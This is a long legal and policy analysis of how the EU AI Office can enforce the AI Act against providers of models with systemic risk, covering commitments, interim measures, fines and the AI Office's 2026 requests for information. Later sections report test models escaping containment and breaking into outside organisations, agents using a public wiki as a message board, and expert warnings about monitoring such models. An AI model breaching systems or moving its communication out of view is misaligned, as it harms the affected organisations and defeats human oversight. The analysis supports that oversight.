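Article 93(3) provides a way around part of this problem. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If, during that dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

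This could stop a provider from changing its criteria when they become inconvenient, which the Code does not do. The invented provider might offer to keep its filter, identity checks and account monitoring in place for any model that scores above 40% on its hacking tests, including the safety margin. It could still raise the tier's threshold in its Framework to 50%, but the safeguards would continue to apply above 40%.

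The offer has to concern mitigation measures, so it is unclear whether a promise to define a tier for harmful manipulation would qualify by itself. Promising to introduce certain safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of manipulative ability probably would qualify, and that promise would have to include the definition.

Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, in which companies can offer commitments to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. One important difference is that Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition regulation, makes breaking a binding commitment itself a ground for a fine, while Article 101 of the AI Act does not. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a commitment the provider volunteered is not obviously a measure the Commission requested.

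The Commission's procedural regulation fills only part of the gap. It lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks a binding commitment. The Commission could then pursue the original breach, or formally request the promised measure and fine the provider if it refused. Either would take longer than penalising the broken commitment directly.

The Commission closes the case when it accepts a provider's commitments, so it should insist on terms that an outsider could check. Accepting "enhanced monitoring of misuse" would leave it worse off than no deal, because it would have closed the case for a promise too vague to check. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to publish the commitments, but publication would let researchers and customers notice when a provider broke them.

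### Urgent cases

A dialogue or an evaluation could take weeks, and the Model Report may arrive only on launch day. Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, and if it finds that the provider appears to have infringed the Act. If a provider had complied with the Act but its model was still dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

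A provider could challenge the legal basis of this power. The regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining decisions. Neither mentions taking a model off the market temporarily. The Commission could answer that a power to withdraw a model includes a power to hold it back temporarily, but the power to withdraw comes from Article 93, which the regulation does not rely on.

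### The provider's right to be heard

Providers have procedural rights at each stage, which the Act borrows from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Article 18 requires an authority to give exact reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to allow the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken.

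The procedural regulation has more detailed rules for fines. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, gives it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, and lets it see the evidence. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the complete documents, while the provider itself gets versions without other companies' secrets. This difference in access matters if the Commission's case relies on comparing the provider's Framework with competitors' Frameworks, because the provider will want to know how their tiers differ from its own.

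The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, for a continuing breach, from the day the breach ends. Each request for information or access, and each invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years, though it can be longer if a case is before the Court of Justice.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

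3% × €500 million = €15 million

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

Small companies therefore face the highest maximum relative to their size, though Article 101 requires every fine to be proportionate. The last row roughly matches Google's parent company, Alphabet, for which Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. That figure assumes that the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary that develops models inside a much larger group might argue that only its own turnover counts.

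Basing the cap on the preceding year's turnover also favours companies that grow quickly. If a provider's turnover rose from €2 billion one year to €10 billion the next, a fine imposed during the second year could not exceed €60 million.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a fine requires intent or negligence, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider commitments that the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, but the article does not specify whether these should lower the fine. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) mentions them only as a possible mitigating factor, and only if the provider has implemented them. A signatory that ignored its Framework would probably not get a lower fine for having written one, and the Commission might argue that breaking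 the commitment made the infringement worse.

The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission would therefore have to persuade judges, as well as its own technical staff, that a provider's criteria were inadequate.

### Five failures and how to prove them

A missing tier is the easiest failure to find, because an official can see it by reading the Framework. If there is no tier for harmful manipulation, the provider cannot argue that manipulation was not a relevant risk, because the Code requires providers to treat it as one. The provider's best defence would be that Article 55 doesn't mention tiers, and that it assessed and mitigated manipulation in another way, for instance by monitoring accounts after release. But it would then not be following the Code on this point, so Article 55(2) would require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".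 The AI Office could ask for that demonstration under Article 91 and, if the provider could not give one, would have a good case for a fine.

If a tier is too vague to measure, the AI Office has to prove that it is. It could ask the provider which results would put a model in the tier and which would not. It could also describe several fictional models to the provider's safety staff and ask them to independently sort the models into two tiers that differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". If the staff often disagreed, the tiers would not be usefully measurable.

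Fining a provider for this would be harder. Negligence would be difficult to establish because the Code doesn't define "measurable" and the provider could point out that most of its competitors use similar language. A dialogue that ends with a clearer tier is more realistic, especially since the Commission may have no power to order the rewrite.

Releasing a model despite a failed criterion is the most serious of the five, and the provider's own records could prove the breach. If the Framework sets the cyber tier at 40%, the Model Report puts the model at 41% after the safety margin, and the safeguards for that tier are missing, the provider would have little to dispute and would find it difficult to call the release an accident. The Commission could seek a fine and request the model's withdrawal, or order interim measures if the danger was urgent.

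However, a provider is unlikely to write down such a clear contradiction. It would more likely shrink the margin from six points to four, report 39% and describe the model as below the tier. The AI Office would then need the working papers. A draft with the six-point margin, dated before the final score, would be strong evidence. Without one, the case would depend on statisticians' arguments about which margin was appropriate.

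The same provider could instead raise its tier from 40% to 50% after seeing the result. The AI Office could easily establish the dates from the changelog and test logs. But the Code does not expressly prohibit the change, so the dates would show a motive without proving a breach. The AI Office would have to prove that setting the tier at 50% was inappropriate, for example by showing that a model at 45% enables attacks that the provider's own risk model had classed as unacceptable. The case would probably fail if the provider could produce a memo from before the tests explaining why 40% was too low.

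This gives companies a reason to set loose criteria, since a company that breaks strict criteria gives the AI Office better evidence than one that meets loose criteria. The AI Office can reduce this problem by questioning loose criteria when it first receives a Framework, before any model has failed them.

The hardest case is a provider that followed its criteria and was wrong. Suppose the invented provider estimated that its model would enable two additional serious attacks a year, and it enabled ten. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If attacks happen independently and average two a year, ten or more would occur in fewer than one year in 10,000. Four or more would occur in about one year in seven, so four attacks would be very weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

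Even ten attacks would show only that the estimate was wrong. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the provider was at least negligent, for example by counting blocked attempts as blocked attackers. Investigators would also have to show that the attackers used the provider's model and could not have succeeded without it.

The measures under Article 93 do not depend on fault. If an evaluation showed that the filter no longer worked, the Commission could demand a better one or restrict the model, even if it could not fine the provider. This power is more useful than a fine when the provider's justification was careful but wrong, because it addresses the remaining risk.

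### Wrong answers as a separate offence

The Commission may also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 55. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for these failures, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

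Fining a provider for a wrong answer may be the AI Office's most practical option. The AI Office would have to prove only that the answer was wrong and that the provider knew or should have known this, not how much risk is acceptable. If it asked what share of *attackers* the filter had stopped, and the provider gave the share of single *attempts* stopped, "95%", the test records would prove the answer wrong. Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

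It is less clear whether a provider can be fined for a misleading Model Report. Article 101(1)(b) refers to requests under Article 91 and then to supplying misleading information, without mentioning Article 91 again. The Future of Life Institute reads both parts as concerning Article 91. On that reading, a false statement in a Model Report would not be punishable under this ground, because signatories send the report to meet the Code's requirements and not in response to a formal request. The AI Office can avoid this uncertainty by asking about the important points again in a formal request. The provider then has to correct its earlier statements or stand by them.

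The Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A provider that stalls is harder to deal with. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the usual term for a daily charge that runs until a company complies, but it does not expressly authorise such a payment or set a rate. The Commission may therefore be limited to a single fine, which a wealthy company might rather pay than hand over its model's weights.

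### Signatories and non-signatories

Both groups have the same duties under Article 55 and face the same maximum fine, but the AI Office would examine them differently.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office examines first | Whether the provider follows the Code and its own Framework | Whether its alternative measures satisfy Article 55 |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer, because regular reports arrive anyway | Probably more, throughout the model's life |
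| Typical evidence of a breach | A departure from criteria that the provider wrote | A gap between its measures and those in the Code |
| Effect on a fine | Commitments that it has implemented may reduce it | No reduction for commitments under the Code |

Signing has a disadvantage that the Commission does not mention in its guidelines. A signatory gives the AI Office its tiers, forecasts, margins and reasons for each release, which can become evidence against it. The Office cannot find a non-signatory in breach of a cyber tier that the company never defined. It would instead have to determine what adequate risk assessment required of that company and defend its answer in court.

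Whether signing is still the better choice depends on how the AI Office behaves. Christoph argues that companies like Meta will have a concrete reason to sign if the AI Office visibly sends non-signatories more requests, but not if it treats both groups alike. The Future of Life Institute sees a risk in the Commission's promise of more trust and a narrower focus for signatories, which makes customer complaints and scientific panel alerts more important for finding what the AI Office misses.

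Refusing to sign the Code is not evidence of a breach, since a non-signatory could set stricter criteria than any signatory and comply fully. But a non-signatory with no acceptance criteria would struggle to explain how it had decided that its risks were under control.

### Older models

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and before then the Commission has little basis for fining providers over the acceptance criteria for those models. The guidelines apply this transition to an older model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle", so a provider has a reason to present a new model as an update of an old one. The AI Office may have to decide whether a release is a new model or an update before it can consider the tiers.

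For newer models, the guidelines announce fines for providers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. This suggests that the Commission is more interested in continuing failures than in those providers had already fixed.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that it left the new enforcement powers over general-purpose models unaffected. However, it extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

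### Whether the AI Office has the people to do it

Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how significant these powers are. Christoph ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI, but thinks their value depends on whether the AI Office uses them early. He would start by asking every signatory to show how it meets its commitments, so that weak practices do not become the accepted standard. His model is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Those early cases produced no fines in the first year, but he believes they made platforms take the law more seriously.

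Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more sceptical in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act leaves providers so much discretion that it could weaken the limits on AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They also think occasional checks are a poor way to oversee systems that act continuously. The procedural regulation partly addresses this second objection, because it provides for the Commission to receive information from providers in real time or close to it. It does not address the first, because the AI Office would still have no official level of risk to compare test results with.

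According to both accounts, the AI Office needs more resources. Christoph says the unit for models with systemic risk is small, and that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's drafters had urged 100 for the AI safety unit. The scientific panel and the AI Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, add expertise but cannot replace full-time investigators.

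The AI Office needs different staff to establish each kind of failure. A lawyer with a checklist can find a missing tier in an afternoon. To show that a provider chose its margin after seeing the score, the Office needs investigators who can reconstruct decisions from drafts and logs. To challenge the estimate of two attacks a year, it needs security researchers who could have made a better estimate, and providers are trying to hire the same people.

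## What has the AI Office done so far?

In the four months after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office publicly used only one of them, the request for information. It asked providers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. None of its public actions has depended on a provider's tiers or acceptance criteria.

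### A year of private dialogues

When the Article 55 duties took effect in August 2025, the AI Office could not yet enforce them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it spent the following year receiving information from providers and holding technical compliance dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The dialogues remain its first choice, and it planned to intensify them after August 2026.

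Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the supervision of that first year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That assessment reflects the providers' side.

Because the dialogues are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office challenged any provider's tiers. Anthropic added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, during this period. The AI Office may have asked for the change, or Anthropic may have noticed that the Code required it. A private conversation can be the quickest way to get a vague tier rewritten, but other providers with equally vague tiers don't learn that the AI Office objected.

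### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55.

The AI Office seems to request information in steps similar to those in EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

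Euractiv interviewed Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, in the week the requests went out. She described three areas of questions on safety and security:

- how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
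- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The three safety topics concern the evidence and safeguards behind a provider's decision, not the level at which it set its tiers, but they could still affect that decision. For example, the invented provider's case for release would fail if someone stole the model. If the provider told the AI Office that its security was weak, that could undermine its finding that the cyber risk was acceptable, even if the Office never asked about the cyber tier.

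In August, Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the AI Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen told news agencies that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Such a request may be the AI Office's main source of information about a developer that hasn't signed the Code, since that developer does not send it a Framework or Model Reports under the Code.

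Reports give different dates for the requests. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent them on 1 September, but Euractiv had already described them on 26 August, so Mätzler's date is more credible. The news probably spread more widely on 1 September, because Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared that day. Mills also writes that all 30 or more companies were asked about safety, security and copyright, whereas Euractiv connects that number only with copyright.

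### Models that escaped from tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Google reported a similar incident involving three companies in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the law required that report, as Soares writes, the failure to report would be much easier to prove than an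 inadequate tier. The AI Office would only have to show that the incident was reportable and that OpenAI had not reported it in time.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. Regnier also warned that an incident report must be precise about the measures a provider plans to take and is not a box-ticking exercise.

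The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their intended objectives. The last warning matters because the Code bases its loss-of-control tiers on capability. If more capable models usually behave less reliably, a higher tier is some evidence of less reliable behaviour, although it can't show how a particular model will behave. The Commission's notice of the meeting doesn't mention a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning to the AI Office.

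By mid-October, the AI Office had also sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen confirmed this in the interview that Inside IT reports, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as part of an investigation into both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office first relied on documents the companies provided voluntarily but found them insufficient.

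It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen describes the requests in October as covering the same three areas as in August, and adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The overlap suggests a single round. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October and asked for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Those questions are more specific than the ones Virkkunen described in August. A separate October round also fits better with her explanation that the AI Office had initially left out some companies it was already talking to.

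### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The models in these incidents were not yet on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models from the Act's scope until the models are on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development.

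Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. The Act's wording supports his second point, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and no developer intended these break-ins.

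On Scannell's reading, the word "development" in Article 55 still has a use. Once a model is on the market, its provider has to deal with any risks that arose during development, such as a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training. The AI Office could also examine how the provider had tested the model and set its criteria before launch, but only after the model had launched.

The Commission told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The notification rule in Article 52 gives this view some support, because a provider may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. That would be odd if the Act did not apply to unreleased models at all. Scannell's side could answer that early notice merely helps the Commission prepare for the launch.

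A Commission official who spoke to Euronews anonymously took a narrower position, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. The company operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

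These positions lead to different dates for the invented provider, which started training on 11 January 2027 and launched its model on 21 June.

| Position | When the AI Office could first act on the model's risks |
| --- | --- |
| Scannell: the Act does not cover testing | 21 June, when the model goes on the market |
| Commission official: the Act covers an escape that affects the EU market | The day of such an escape, or 21 June if there is none |
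| Commission statement: the duties cover the whole lifecycle | 11 January, when the large training run starts |

The official's position is the hardest to derive from the text. If Article 55 already applied during testing, the AI Office should not need to wait for an escape before acting. If it didn't apply, the provider had no duty under it to prevent the escape, and it is hard to see how the escape could create that duty afterwards. The official may have been describing how the Commission will set its priorities, which would make more sense. But then a provider with poor containment would face no action unless an escape happened.

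Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it is unlikely to resolve the question because an accidental break-in doesn't fit the definition. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The Commission would have a better argument if the escaped model was a further-trained version of one already on the market, because Article 55 clearly applies to the released model and covers risks from its development.

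Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models in testing. Gori pointed to a related problem in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, a regulator might have to consider what the company did to prevent the escape, as well as whether the company intended it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

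The dispute also affects how acceptance criteria can be enforced. Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release, so a signatory that kept training a model with unacceptable risks would break its commitment under either lawyer's reading. But on Scannell's reading, the signatory would not breach the Act, so the Commission could not fine it until it released the model.

### New ways to check what providers claim

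The AI Office has also been working on who should test models. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In October, it published its conclusions in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It concluded that evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes these as its current views, which may change.

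A scoring system for outside evaluators would make it easier to police the Code's exception for providers that cannot find qualified ones. The AI Office now has to judge case by case whether a provider was unable to find any. With published scores, it could identify suitable evaluators that the provider had not approached. But if the system heavily penalized evaluators for taking any fee from a provider, few would qualify, and more providers could use the exception.

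The next workshop, planned for January 2027, is about embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments in which independent evaluators get extended, employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office wants advice on what evaluators should see, including incident records, monitoring systems and models that the company uses only internally. It is also asking what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds the company could delay or redact their reports.

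An embedded evaluator could help the AI Office find out whether a provider changed a tier or a safety margin because of a test result. The evaluator could observe such changes from inside the company as results came in, so the AI Office would depend less on old drafts and logs. If the provider agreed to the arrangement, the evaluator could also examine models still in testing while the dispute over Article 2(8) remained unresolved.

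The AI Office is considering cooling-off periods and rotation for embedded evaluators, because months inside a company can weaken their independence. It particularly welcomes proposals from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to do them soon, so some of the people who help define the role may later compete for the work.

On 28 October, the European Commission published a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility inside the provider. The Code divides this responsibility into overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The analysis concentrates on how to allocate these four tasks because it finds that allocation most needs clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and the AI Office could use the analysis's checklist to ask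 who can block a release. The wording on acceptance criteria that most needs interpretation is in Commitment 4, where providers and the AI Office could disagree about what makes a tier "measurable" or "appropriate".

All this work depends on a small staff. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's drafters had urged 100. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is helping, and by September it was testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. This gives the EU some evidence about cyber capabilities that does not come from the developers.

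### The investigations in preparation

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Stanciuc, proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' replies. So by 6 December, neither company had faced formal proceedings or a fine over the incidents.

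People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Investigators pursuing that theory could look at the acceptance criteria and ask which cyber and loss-of-control tiers each company had assigned to the model before the test, what safeguards its Framework required at those tiers, and whether the safeguards were in place. They could also ask whether the criteria covered the test, since both companies' compliance frameworks apply to only some internal uses.

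The Commission could also base its case on weak containment or late reporting, without addressing the risk tiers. That case would be easier to prove, but it would not show other providers what counts as an adequate tier.

Critics want the AI Office to move faster. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a market restriction could simply say it had shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit suggested checking whether signatories follow their commitments under the Code. Such a check would bring the tiers directly into an enforcement case. He also suggested clarifying which safeguards the Commission could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes a safety problem.

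Virkkunen has hinted at a stricter view of the tiers than the Code's. In the interview reported by Inside IT, she said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with its highest cyber rating. The Code allows such a release if the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Her remark was not a legal interpretation, but if the Commission treated a high rating as a reason to forbid a release, providers would have a strong incentive to rate their models lower.
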